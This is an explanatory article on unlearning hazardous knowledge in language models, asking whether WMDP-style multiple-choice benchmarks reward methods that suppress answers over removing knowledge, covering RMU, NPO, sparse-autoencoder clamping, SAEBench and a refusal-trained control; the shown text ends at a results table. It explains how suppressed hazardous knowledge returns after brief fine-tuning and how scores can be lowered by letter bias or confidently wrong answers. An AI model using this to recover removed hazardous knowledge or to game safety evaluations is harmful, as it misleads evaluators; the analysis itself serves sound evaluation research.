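# Do multiple-choice hazard benchmarks favor suppressing answers over removing knowledge?

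## Hazard benchmarks, unlearning methods, and the difference between suppression and removal

Unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge. The idea grew out of privacy law, under which a person may ask a company to delete their data. Unlearning was meant to do this without training a new model from scratch. Since 2024, safety researchers have also tried it on hazardous knowledge, mainly the kinds of biology and computer security that could help someone prepare an attack. They usually test the model with multiple-choice questions on the hazardous subject before and after unlearning, and rank highest the method that lowers its accuracy the most without making it much worse at everything else.

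A model may score low on a multiple-choice hazard benchmark because it has lost the knowledge, or because the knowledge is still in its weights (the numbers that training sets and that the model uses on every input) but the model fails to produce it when asked. Either way, the score can be near 25%, the expected score from blind guessing on a four-option test. Anyone who can retrain the model will notice the difference, though, because knowledge that is still in the weights may return after very little further training.

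Critics of using multiple-choice hazard benchmarks to measure unlearning argue that the benchmarks reward fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that only suppresses correct answers without removing the underlying knowledge. Some suspect that this is why rival methods built on sparse autoencoders look weak.

### WMDP and how it scores a model

The hazard benchmark used is almost always the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) released 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. (An earlier release, announced in a Center for AI Safety post of the same name, had 4,157 questions, so older figures may not match newer ones.) Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each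 one. The writers deliberately tested precursors, neighbors or components of dangerous knowledge, rather than the dangerous knowledge itself, so that nobody could learn much from the public file.

That makes WMDP a proxy, which Li and colleagues tested with 122 biology questions they had withheld during the writing as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, was about as accurate on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. So the public questions seem to track more sensitive ones of the same form. But the private questions are also multiple-choice, so this test cannot show whether the multiple-choice format is the problem.

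According to Li and colleagues, a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine facts into a working plan, but a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. Most of the later dispute is about the inference from low scores, which holds only if a model with the knowledge would have scored higher.

Unlearning methods train on two sets of texts rather than on the benchmark questions. The forget set contains the knowledge to remove, and the retain set contains the knowledge to keep. For biology, the forget set consists of the research papers behind the questions. For cybersecurity, it consists of passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which Li and colleagues found by keyword search and then filtered with another language model. They also built retain sets of harmless biology and computer science texts, but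 their method worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set, so they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead.

Scoring works by letter. The evaluator shows the model the question, the four options and the word "Answer:", and reads off how probable the model finds each of A, B, C and D as the next token (a token is a word or piece of a word). The most probable letter counts as the answer. Take an invented question: *Which of these birds cannot fly? A. Swallow. B. Ostrich. C. Heron. D. Gull.* Suppose the probabilities come out like this, with the small remainder going to other tokens:

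| Next token | Original model | Same model after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| B (correct) | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The original model gets the point and the altered one gets nothing, although the altered model still ranks the ostrich a close second. Letter scoring ignores that margin, as well as the probability the model assigns to the word "ostrich" (the alternative, text scoring, compares the full wording of the options). A model that had learned to always answer A would fail this question even if it could write a sound paragraph on flightless birds. On a test with evenly spread answers, it would score about 25%, the same as random guessing.

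A method could lower a model's WMDP score to 25% by damaging the model's general abilities, so researchers also report a second test. MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions on general subjects, scored by letter in the same way, and a good unlearning method should barely change the model's score on it. MMLU can detect when a model has lost the ability to answer by letter at all. It is much less useful for detecting a failure that occurs only when the text looks like virology, because few of its questions do. Li and colleagues added MT-Bench, which grades multi-turn conversation, to check that the model still responds sensibly.

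### Fine-tuning methods: RMU and NPO

The same paper introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which later methods tried to outperform. RMU acts on activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes a text. Unlike the model's weights, activations change from one text to the next.

Make two copies of the model, one frozen and one to be updated, and pick a layer $\ell$ fairly early in the network. Draw a random direction $\mathbf{u}$, a vector of length 1, and keep it for the whole of training. Then feed in forget-set text and penalize the updated model for every token whose activation at layer $\ell$ is far from a scaled-up copy of $\mathbf{u}$:

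$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|_2^2\right]$$

$D_{\text{forget}}$ is the forget set, $x_f$ is a text from it, $L_f$ is the number of tokens in that text, and $t$ runs over those tokens. $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the updated model's activation vector at layer $\ell$ for token $t$, and the number $c$ sets the size of the target vector. The double bars with the exponent denote squared distance, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over texts.

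Next, feed in retain-set text and penalize any drift from the frozen copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

The symbols match those above, with $D_{\text{retain}}$, $x_r$ and $L_r$ for the retain set, its texts and their lengths, and $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ for the original model's activation on the same token. Training minimizes the weighted sum

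$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

where $\alpha$ says how much the retained text counts. Li and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, with $\ell = 7$ and $c = 6.5$. They changed weights only in layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it.

The direction $\mathbf{u}$ has no meaning. An earlier version of the method, CUT, steered activations on hazardous text toward a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding, but Li and colleagues then found that the size of the activations mattered, not the direction. Later layers cannot process the oversized vectors they receive, so the answer degrades. On this account, the model's processing breaks at an early layer whenever the text looks hazardous, while most of the network keeps its original weights. Li and colleagues themselves wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more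 than unlearns it".

By the benchmark's own measure RMU did very well. Li and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent:

| Model | WMDP biology, before → after | WMDP cybersecurity, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

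None of the three older methods that they ran on Zephyr-7B came close. The best of them on biology, SCRUB, got the score down to 43.8% and lost about seven points on MMLU. (Chemistry is missing from the table because Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn it. They doubted that the benefit would outweigh the cost to general ability.)

The raw percentages include correct guesses. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy will be $k + (1-k)/4$. On that crude assumption, Zephyr-7B's biology score corresponds to knowing about 52% of the answers before RMU and about 8% after. The 8% is probably not noise, since pure guessing on 1,273 questions would usually score within a point or two of 25%. Some of it could come from clues in the wording of the options, which would help even a model that knows no virology.

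The MMLU average also obscures that RMU lowers accuracy most on subjects close to the forget set, including on harmless material. Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on MMLU's virology questions and from 65.0% to 45.0% on computer security, but only by about five points on college biology and one on college computer science.

The other fine-tuning method that recurs in this debate is Negative Preference Optimization, or NPO. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed to minimize

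$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

which lowers the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ that the model gives to a forget-set answer $y$ after prompt $x$, relative to the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ under the original model, with $\beta$ a positive constant. The push fades as that ratio shrinks, whereas plain gradient ascent (training the model to predict the forget set badly, which is what NPO turns into as $\beta$ approaches zero) keeps pushing at full strength and soon reduces the model to gibberish.

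NPO changes output probabilities, while RMU changes activations partway through the network. Neither objective contains a term for how easily the knowledge could return.

### Sparse autoencoders and clamping

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network that rewrites a model's activations in a more readable form. An activation vector is hard to interpret because each of its entries is involved in many unrelated concepts. The SAE expresses the vector as a sum of a few features from a long list, and many of these features represent something a person can name.

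Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the activation vector at one layer for one token. In the usual design, an encoder first computes a strength for every feature on the list:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ are a matrix and a vector that the SAE has learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then builds an approximation of the original vector from the features that are active:

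$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its direction in activation space, and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ is a learned offset. Training makes $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ as close to $\mathbf{x}$ as possible while penalizing the number or total strength of active features, and this penalty makes the description sparse.

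In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) sought a form of unlearning that a person could inspect. Their main comparison used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with about 16,000 features, roughly 59 of them active on an average token. One feature they studied closely, from an SAE on a sister model, fires on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. To choose features for unlearning, they counted how often each fired on the forget set and the retain set, discarded those that fired too often on the retain set, and kept those that fired most on the forget set.

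They then clamped the chosen features. Whenever feature $i$ fires, its strength $f_i$ gives way to a fixed negative number $-c$ (a different $c$ from the one in RMU), and when it does not fire nothing happens. With everything else in the activation left alone, the new vector is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (f_i + c)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

If the feature had strength 2 and is clamped to $-20$, the model continues with an activation vector shifted 22 units against $\mathbf{d}_i$. Only 2 of those units cancel the feature's contribution. The other 20 push the activation well past neutral, to a value it would not normally take.

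On one test question, Farrell and colleagues set the evolution feature to zero, and the model still gave the correct letter a probability above 0.99. The probability began to fall when they clamped the feature at around $-10$ to $-15$, and by about $-20$ the model was just as confident in a wrong letter. Removing the feature's contribution did not make the model fail, which is some reason to doubt that the feature stored the fact.

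Clamping uses code that runs alongside the model to edit its activations, and it leaves the weights unchanged. In this first trial, it caused worse side effects than RMU on unrelated multiple-choice questions. The argument over whether the benchmark was a fair test of clamping starts from that result.

All three methods date from 2024, and newer ones have overtaken them. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) builds on RMU but criticizes it for perturbing activations without regard to which features it disturbs. The test questions have changed less than the methods, and *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) still uses the same 1,273 on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing methods create an "illusion of forgetting", removing sensitive outputs but leaving the knowledge intact in the hidden representations.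 It includes SAE-based methods among those that don't guarantee that knowledge is eliminated.

### What separates suppression from removal

Researchers distinguish removal from suppression in several ways. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) defines removal methods as those that target the influence of training data on a model's parameters, and suppression methods as those that target what appears in its outputs. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, classifies methods by their intention. "Removal-intended" methods typically use gradient ascent to change the weights, while "suppression-intended" methods may intervene on the input, the hidden state or the output scores.

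Sorting unlearning methods by their aim or by whether they change a model's weights is a reasonable way to organize the literature. It is less useful for judging a particular model, because a method that aims to remove knowledge can fail. RMU and NPO both change the weights, but the weights may still contain the knowledge afterward. The outcome matters more here, and since nobody can yet inspect a model's weights to determine whether they contain a given fact, the practical way to define the outcome is by how much effort it takes to recover the knowledge.

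The natural standard of comparison is a filtered model, one whose developers kept the hazardous texts out of training from the start. Zhang and colleagues use a close relative of this idea when they define perfect unlearning as behaving like a model retrained on the retain set alone. Behavior on a fixed set of questions is too weak a criterion for the present purpose, however, since a suppressed model can match a filtered one on every question in the test. The cost of relearning asks for more. Write $N_{\text{unlearned}}(a)$ for the amount of further training that brings the unlearned model up to accuracy $a$ on the hazardous questions, and $N_{\text{filtered}}(a)$ for the amount that a comparable filtered model needs with the same kind of data. Then:

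- **Removal** means that the knowledge is no longer in the weights, so that $N_{\text{unlearned}}(a) \approx N_{\text{filtered}}(a)$. Getting it back costs about as much as teaching it to a model that never had it.
- **Suppression** means that the knowledge is still in the weights and the model does not express it, so that $N_{\text{unlearned}}(a)$ is far smaller than $N_{\text{filtered}}(a)$.

Suppression and removal are two ends of a scale. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a filtered model has to train on 50,000 documents before it reaches 60%. If an unlearned model reaches 60% after 500 documents, its knowledge was suppressed. If it needs 40,000, removal is a fair description. A model that needs 10,000 falls somewhere between, and there is no point in forcing either label on it.

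The kind of data matters as much as the quantity. If the texts in such a test contain the facts that the questions cover, accuracy may rise only because the model has just learned those facts, as a filtered model would. Rising accuracy on facts missing from the texts is much better evidence that the model had the knowledge already. Deeb and Roger (2024) built their datasets in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* to measure how much knowledge a method has hidden without removing it from the weights.

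*SoK* treats suppression as more pragmatic than removal for some purposes. It points out that true removal often means modifying all of a model's parameters, which scales badly and may make the model less useful, and that complete erasure is hard to guarantee. Whether suppression is good enough depends on who will be using the model.

### Prompts only, or the weights as well

Some users can reach a model only through an interface, where they send prompts and get back text, perhaps with the scores that the model assigned to each token. They cannot look at its activations or edit its layers. Li and colleagues designed RMU with these users in mind, and chose question-answering accuracy as the main measure because these users see only outputs. Suppression that held up under every possible prompt would protect against them as well as removal would. It is unclear whether suppression does hold up,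 because users can try many phrasings and some will use automated attacks. Farrell and colleagues similarly argue that clamping leaves the knowledge in the weights but may still prevent harmful outputs when users have only this kind of access.

Some commercial interfaces complicate this a little by letting customers fine-tune a model on their own data without giving them the weights. Li and colleagues answer that the provider can apply unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning, immediately before the model goes into service, to undo any relearning. That works as long as the provider does it each time and unlearning does not also remove harmless things that the customer paid to add.

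Other users hold the weights themselves, usually because the developer published them, and they can always train the model again after unlearning. Clamping gives no protection here, because it is implemented in code outside the weights, and a user who runs the model without that code recovers the original model without any further training. Fine-tuning methods such as RMU change the weights, and how much protection they give depends on how far $N_{\text{unlearned}}$ falls short of $N_{\text{filtered}}$. Li and colleagues tested this on RMU, their own method. They applied it to Mistral-7B, the base model of Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the model on the cybersecurity forget set, and its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions recovered. They concluded that RMU does not mitigate the risk from open models, and described relearning as outside the threat they had set out to address.

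Someone with the model's weights can recover suppressed knowledge with a short fine-tuning run, but would have to teach the model removed knowledge from the beginning. A WMDP score taken right after unlearning is the same in both cases.

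## How sparse-autoencoder clamping came out behind fine-tuning

Farrell, Lau and Conmy compared clamping with RMU in October 2024. Both methods lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to similar levels, and clamping did worse only in its side effects. How much this difference should count against sparse autoencoders depends on how the experiment chose its questions, features and measures of damage.

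### The 24 orders

Farrell and colleagues used two small open models from Google, gemma-2b-it and its successor gemma-2-2b-it. Small models get many WMDP questions right by luck, and unlearning can't prevent lucky guesses. To find the questions that a model really knew, they gave it each of the 1,273 biology questions with the four options in all $4! = 24$ possible orders. The correct option appears at each letter in six of these orders, so a model that always answers A gets 6 of the 24 right. A model that guesses at random also gets 6 right on average. Farrell and colleagues kept a question only if the model answered it correctly all 24 times.

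The older Gemma passed on 172 questions (14% of the total) and the newer one on 522 (41%). On these questions a model starts at 100% by construction, whereas Li and colleagues scored RMU on all the questions, where Zephyr-7B started at 63.7%. Accuracies on such selected questions shouldn't be pooled with accuracies on the full benchmark, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies.

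The filter removes lucky guesses of a letter, but not shortcuts that depend on the options' wording, which stays the same when the options are reordered. Farrell and colleagues found several such shortcuts. The longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions. Options such as "All of the above" are usually correct, and the older Gemma tended to pick "All of the above" even when reordering had put it first, where the phrase makes no sense. When the researchers showed the older Gemma only the options, without the question, it still chose correctly in all 24 orders for 39 of its 172 questions, and in at least 20 orders for 72 of them.

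If none of those 39 answers depends on biology, a model that had lost all its knowledge of biology but kept its test-taking habits would get them right, plus about a quarter of the other 133, and score a little above 40% on the filtered set. That estimate is probably too high, since a model that knows some biology may recognize one option as the only true statement without seeing the question. Still, 25% is a doubtful target for real ignorance on this set, and an intervention that reaches it may have impaired some test-taking ability along with the biology.

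### Choosing which features to clamp

For the newer Gemma, Farrell and colleagues took their SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection. They chose features using the SAE for layer 3 activations, set a 1% limit on how often a feature could fire on the retain set, and kept 20 features. Google had trained these SAEs on the base model, before instruction tuning, so they might not work on the tuned one. To check, Farrell and colleagues replaced each model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting web text. The added loss was 0.863 for the base model and 0.886 for the tuned one, close enough to suggest that the SAE transfers.

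For the older Gemma they trained their own SAE at layer 9, on 120 million tokens of web pages. Here they also tried a different way of choosing features, which starts from the test questions. For each question, take the logit of the correct letter (the raw score that the model turns into a probability) and subtract the mean logit of the three wrong letters. Call this margin $m$. The contribution of feature $i$ to the margin is roughly

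$$a_i = f_i\,\left(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\, m\right)$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's strength, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its direction, and the gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\, m$ describes how the margin responds to small changes in the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$. They computed this at each position in the prompt, clamped each of the 20 top-ranked features to $-20$, and checked whether the model's answer changed. They then ran the candidates on about 300 MMLU questions from unrelated subjects and dropped any feature that caused more than about three errors.

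The MMLU check was meant to weed out features related to multiple-choice questions in general. A search for features that raise the correct letter above the others will also find some that help the model answer by letter and have nothing to do with viruses. A further check on web text was useful because 3 to 5% of the features greatly increased loss without improving the unlearning.

On the older Gemma, this method produced slightly fewer side effects than choosing features by frequency. But it can overfit because it picks features using the same kind of question that later determines the score, so it was also run with separate questions for choosing and testing. Choosing by frequency doesn't use the questions. Farrell and colleagues left open which approach is best.

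### What one feature did to one question

The most detailed look at clamping concerns the evolution feature in the older Gemma. Setting this feature to zero had no effect, but clamping it at about $-18$ to $-20$ left the model assigning more than 99% probability to a wrong answer. The clamped model got the question wrong in 19 of the 24 possible orders of the options and right in 5. Farrell and colleagues reasoned that a model without the knowledge should get at most 6 orders right, so this result counts as unlearned.

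They also asked whether the clamp had destroyed the knowledge or only replaced the right answer with a wrong one. The 99% is hard to explain if the knowledge was destroyed. A person who has never heard of penguins, asked which of four birds cannot fly, might well pick the wrong bird but would have no reason to be certain. A model that lacks the knowledge should likewise spread its probability over several options, unless their wording misleads it.

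The count of 19 wrong orders does not establish how the model chose its answers. A model that always chose the same letter would get 18 of the 24 orders wrong, and one that guessed at random would average 18. A model that always chose the same wrong option, whatever its letter, would get all 24 wrong. So 19 is closer to what a fixed letter or guessing would produce, but it would also result if the model chose that wrong option in 19 orders and kept its original, correct answer in the other 5.

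A successful clamp may also reveal little about how the model arrived at its original answer. An edit to a model's activations can change the answer by sending a signal along a route that the model was not using before, as Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate with a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues (2024).

In an abstract for a 2024 workshop, Farrell and colleagues wrote that single features could "unlearn biology-related knowledge with minimal side-effects". In the abstract of their full paper, they claimed only that single features can unlearn a subset of the WMDP biology questions, with minimal side effects outside biology. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, because they measured changed answers to particular questions.

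### Random directions

When a feature is clamped, the SAE's encoder determines when the intervention happens, which is whenever the feature fires, and the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ determines what the intervention adds to the activation. Farrell and colleagues tested whether the direction matters by replacing the decoder vectors with random ones, so that the intervention happened at the same moments but shifted the activation in a meaningless direction.

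If random directions work as well as the learned ones, the SAE mainly detects biology text, and any large enough change to the activations will disrupt the answer. Clamping would then be similar to RMU, which also steers activations on hazardous text toward a random direction. If the learned directions work better, they presumably encode something specific to biology.

The learned directions did better than random ones on one model but not on the other. This difference may not be due to the models themselves, because the experiments also differed in the layer, in who had trained the SAE and on what, and possibly in how well the chosen features matched the questions. The test therefore shows that a meaningful direction is sometimes unnecessary, but it doesn't show when.

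### The comparison with RMU

Farrell and colleagues then clamped several features at once, which let them unlearn questions on more than one topic, and compared the results with RMU. They plotted accuracy on the filtered WMDP questions against two measures of damage. One was accuracy on selected MMLU questions. The other was the loss added on OpenWebText, a large collection of ordinary web pages, which indicates how much worse the model has become at predicting the next token. (An added loss of 0.1 means that the probability of the correct next token falls by about 10% on average.)

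| Measure | What the model has to do | Clamping compared with RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology accuracy | Choose a letter | Similar |
| Accuracy on selected MMLU questions | Choose a letter | More damage |
| Loss added on OpenWebText | Predict ordinary text | Apparently less damage |

Farrell and colleagues concluded that clamping had "similar or larger unwanted side-effects" than RMU, and that either the SAEs or the ways of intervening with them would have to improve before they could match fine-tuning. This unfavorable verdict rested on a multiple-choice measure of side effects, since the hazard scores were about equal and the web text, if anything, favored clamping. (They also noticed that the model treated with RMU answered A 62% of the time, which bears on what RMU had done to it.)

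Each measure of damage favors one of the two methods. Farrell and colleagues had chosen features that rarely fire on ordinary text, and clamping does nothing where none of them fires. Even severe damage where one does fire would hardly change an average over many web pages. RMU changes weights in three layers and can shift every prediction slightly, so an average over all tokens reflects more of its damage.

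MMLU is biased in the opposite direction, because even a small shift in probability can change the chosen letter and make the whole question wrong. Some of the clamped features may also have helped the model with multiple-choice questions in general, which is the problem that the MMLU check on the older Gemma was meant to catch. If so, part of the drop on MMLU came from damage to the model's ability to answer by letter, and the model may have kept more of its general knowledge than its score reflects. This is a guess that the experiments can't confirm, because nobody scored the full wording of the options or had the clamped model write out its answers. The simpler possibility is that clamping did disturb knowledge of other subjects.

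The details mostly disappeared when other researchers cited the result. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that RMU seemed to outperform clamping, and *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) describes clamping as inferior to RMU on WMDP's biology questions. A reader could easily take the latter to mean that clamping had lowered the hazard score by less. (Both papers propose altered SAE methods that they say do better.)

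### How SAEBench made the procedure a standard metric

Researchers soon also used the procedure of Farrell and colleagues to test SAEs. There are many ways to train an SAE and no agreed way to tell which is best, so Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) released *SAEBench*, a suite of eight metrics that includes unlearning, and ran it on more than 200 SAEs. They had published a trial version in December 2024, less than two months after the original experiment appeared, and Farrell, Lau and Conmy helped implement the unlearning metric.

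The metric keeps the filter, so it uses only questions that the original model answers correctly in every order. It measures side effects on four MMLU subjects: high school US history, high school geography, college computer science and human aging. For each SAE, Karvonen and colleagues try two limits on how often a feature may fire on the retain set (0.1% and 1%), two numbers of features (10 and 20) and four strengths of clamping (25, 50, 100 and 200). That makes 16 settings. They discard every setting that doesn't keep MMLU accuracy above 0.99, and take the lowest WMDP biology accuracy among those that remain:

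$$A^{*} = \min_{s\,:\,A_{\text{MMLU}}(s)\,>\,0.99} A_{\text{WMDP}}(s)$$

Here $s$ is a setting, and $A_{\text{MMLU}}(s)$ and $A_{\text{WMDP}}(s)$ are the accuracies under that setting on the filtered questions. A lower $A^{*}$ means a better SAE by this metric. With invented numbers for three of the settings, the selection works like this:

| Setting | MMLU accuracy | WMDP biology accuracy | Outcome |
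|---|---|---|---|
| 10 features, strength 25 | 1.000 | 0.86 | Allowed |
| 20 features, strength 50 | 0.993 | 0.61 | Allowed, and gives the result |
| 20 features, strength 200 | 0.984 | 0.22 | Discarded |

The rule is very strict about side effects that show up in multiple choice. The discarded setting gets no credit, although it would have eliminated most of the correct hazard answers while losing less than 1% more of the MMLU questions. As a rough comparison, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by one point from 58.1, a 1.7% drop. That figure covers all subjects, including biology, so it isn't strictly comparable, but a loss of that size on the four chosen subjects would have disqualified RMU.

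On the hazard questions, any method of producing wrong letters improves the score. Clamping a feature that fires on all biology, so that the model answers D, would bring accuracy down to 25% and leave history and geography untouched, which would score very well. A feature that made the model switch to a definite wrong option would score even better. The filtered questions start at 100%, and the rule has no floor at 25%, so a confidently wrong model can reach 0% and score better than a model that knows nothing. Replacing right answers with wrong ones, which worried Farrell and colleagues in the single-feature study, would earn the best possible score.

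The metric also doesn't penalize damage to harmless biology, since none of the four subjects tests it directly. On the full MMLU, RMU did the most damage in virology, which is close to the forget set, and the metric would miss damage of that kind. The reported score is also the best of 16 attempts, selected and scored on the same questions, so some of the difference between two SAEs with similar scores is probably luck.

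In fairness to Karvonen and colleagues, they built the metric to compare SAEs with one another, not with RMU. Every SAE gets the same questions and the same kind of clamp, so a flaw in the questions would not necessarily change the ranking. They also acknowledge that Gemma-2-2B, their main model, did well enough for a meaningful measurement on only one of the existing unlearning test sets, the WMDP biology questions.

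Even as a comparison among SAEs, the metric seems to depend heavily on which layer is clamped. On the Gemma Scope SAEs, unlearning worked best at earlier layers. At the last layer Karvonen and colleagues tested (layer 19 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 31 in Gemma-2-9B), the unlearning scores were near zero, meaning almost no unlearning, whatever the size of the SAE. Yet SAEs at later layers did better on sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to identify a concept in a text. So the features that best identify a concept are not the ones whose clamping most lowers the hazard score. A likely reason is that by the later layers the model may already have moved the information it needs from the words of the question to the final position, where it picks a letter, so clamping features on the earlier words comes too late to change the answer. Karvonen and colleagues describe this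 effect for a spelling task, and it would explain the unlearning scores as well.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that a successful clamp proves little, because steering a few key features can change a model's behavior even when the concept is spread over many others. For two of their other metrics, they therefore set the chosen features to zero, which completely removes a concept's influence only if they have chosen every feature that represents it. The feature zeroed for the question about evolution had failed this stricter test.

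## The case that the benchmark rewards suppression

A method can do well on both WMDP and MMLU by making the model recognize hazardous text and pick wrong letters. A method that removed the knowledge from the weights would score no better. Removal seems harder than suppression, so tuning a method against these two scores will tend to produce suppression. A further suspicion is that SAE methods look weak because the benchmarks favor suppression.

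Many authors accept that a low benchmark score doesn't prove knowledge has been removed. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) count unlearning as a failure if there is even one way to recover significant accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data that has little to do with the hazardous knowledge. Tests of a model's outputs can't rule out such recovery, so they want future evaluations to measure how much knowledge is gone from the weights. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) call lower multiple-choice accuracy necessary but not sufficient for unlearning. Otherwise, they point out, teaching a model to answer A every time would count as unlearning.

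None of these authors says that this is why SAEs look weak, and neither do Farrell and colleagues, who had the most reason to. They noticed flaws in the WMDP questions but blamed clamping's poor result on the SAEs and the way of intervening. They proposed trying wider SAEs, comparing clamping with other ways of steering activations, and studying its effects on later layers, but they did not propose a different test. No one seems to have clearly made the claim about SAEs in print, so it is better treated as an inference from the criticism of the scores.

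### What can bring a score down to 25%

A model may score near 25% because it doesn't know the answers, refuses to give them, produces broken output, or favors one letter. Written answers make some of these causes easy to tell apart. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) asked several models for the birth date of an author from TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors whom researchers teach to a model and then try to make it forget. A model that had never learned about this author gave a wrong but plausible date. A model that had learned to refuse said that it couldn't provide the information, and one treated with a variant of gradient ascent repeated a Cyrillic token about 60 times. On a multiple-choice version of the question, all three might have chosen the same wrong letter.

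RMU usually produces broken output. Łucki and colleagues report that models treated with it write gibberish when they detect hazardous content, and Easley and Farquhar also found strings of nonsense in the answers of RMU-treated models. This is expected, since RMU feeds oversized vectors to the later layers. The gibberish doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone, because a model may be unable to write a sentence about a subject and still have the facts in its weights.

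Refusal is a less obvious cause of low scores, because letter scoring ignores it. A refusing model scores near 25% only if its training has also disturbed how it ranks the four letters. Łucki and colleagues chose this scoring to detect knowledge behind a refusal.

How the evaluator reads the answer letters can also affect the score. Easley and Farquhar add up the probabilities of equivalent tokens, such as "A" and "a", and found that this often changed the top answer. In an invented example, a model might give 0.30 to "B", 0.25 to "A", 0.15 to "a" and 0.05 to "b". An evaluator who looked only at capitals would record B, although A leads by 0.40 to 0.35 when both cases are counted. A method that shifts some probability from capitals to lowercase letters could therefore lower the score without changing which option the model prefers.

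The best evidence of a favorite letter comes from Farrell and colleagues, whose RMU-treated model answered A on 62% of questions, against 25% before. Suppose that the treated model answers A on a share $p$ of the questions regardless of their content, and answers the others exactly as the original model did. Then

$$p + 0.25\,(1-p) = 0.62, \qquad p = \frac{0.62-0.25}{0.75} \approx 0.493$$

The original model (the older Gemma) got 560 of the 1,273 biology questions right, or 44.0%. If the correct answers are evenly spread over the four letters, an automatic A is right 25% of the time, and the treated model's expected accuracy is

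$$0.493 \times 25\% + 0.507 \times 44.0\% \approx 34.6\%$$

So the habit alone could eliminate about half of the model's accuracy above chance, even if every fact were still in the weights.

This is only an illustration. Farrell and colleagues don't say which set of questions the 62% covers, and the treated model may not have answered the other questions as before. On the 172 questions that the original model always got right, the same habit would lower accuracy from 100% to about 63%, so RMU must have done something more if it brought that score close to chance. The habit could also result from ignorance, since a model that has lost the relevant knowledge still has to put some letter first and may fall back on A. A filtered model might do the same. The 62% is a good reason to distrust the score but weak evidence that RMU suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

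### A model trained to refuse scores as well as the unlearned ones

Łucki and colleagues compared RMU and NPO with a control that is not an unlearning method. They trained Zephyr-7B with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method of safety training that raises the probability of a preferred response and lowers that of a rejected one. They used a language model to turn the forget texts into questions. For each hazardous question, the preferred response was one of 80 stock refusals, and the rejected response was the full correct option. They also mixed in ordinary conversations and harmless questions for which the answer was preferred to a refusal.

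| Zephyr-7B after | WMDP biology, % | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 64.4 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 29.9 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.1 |
| DPO | 27.9 | 49.7 |

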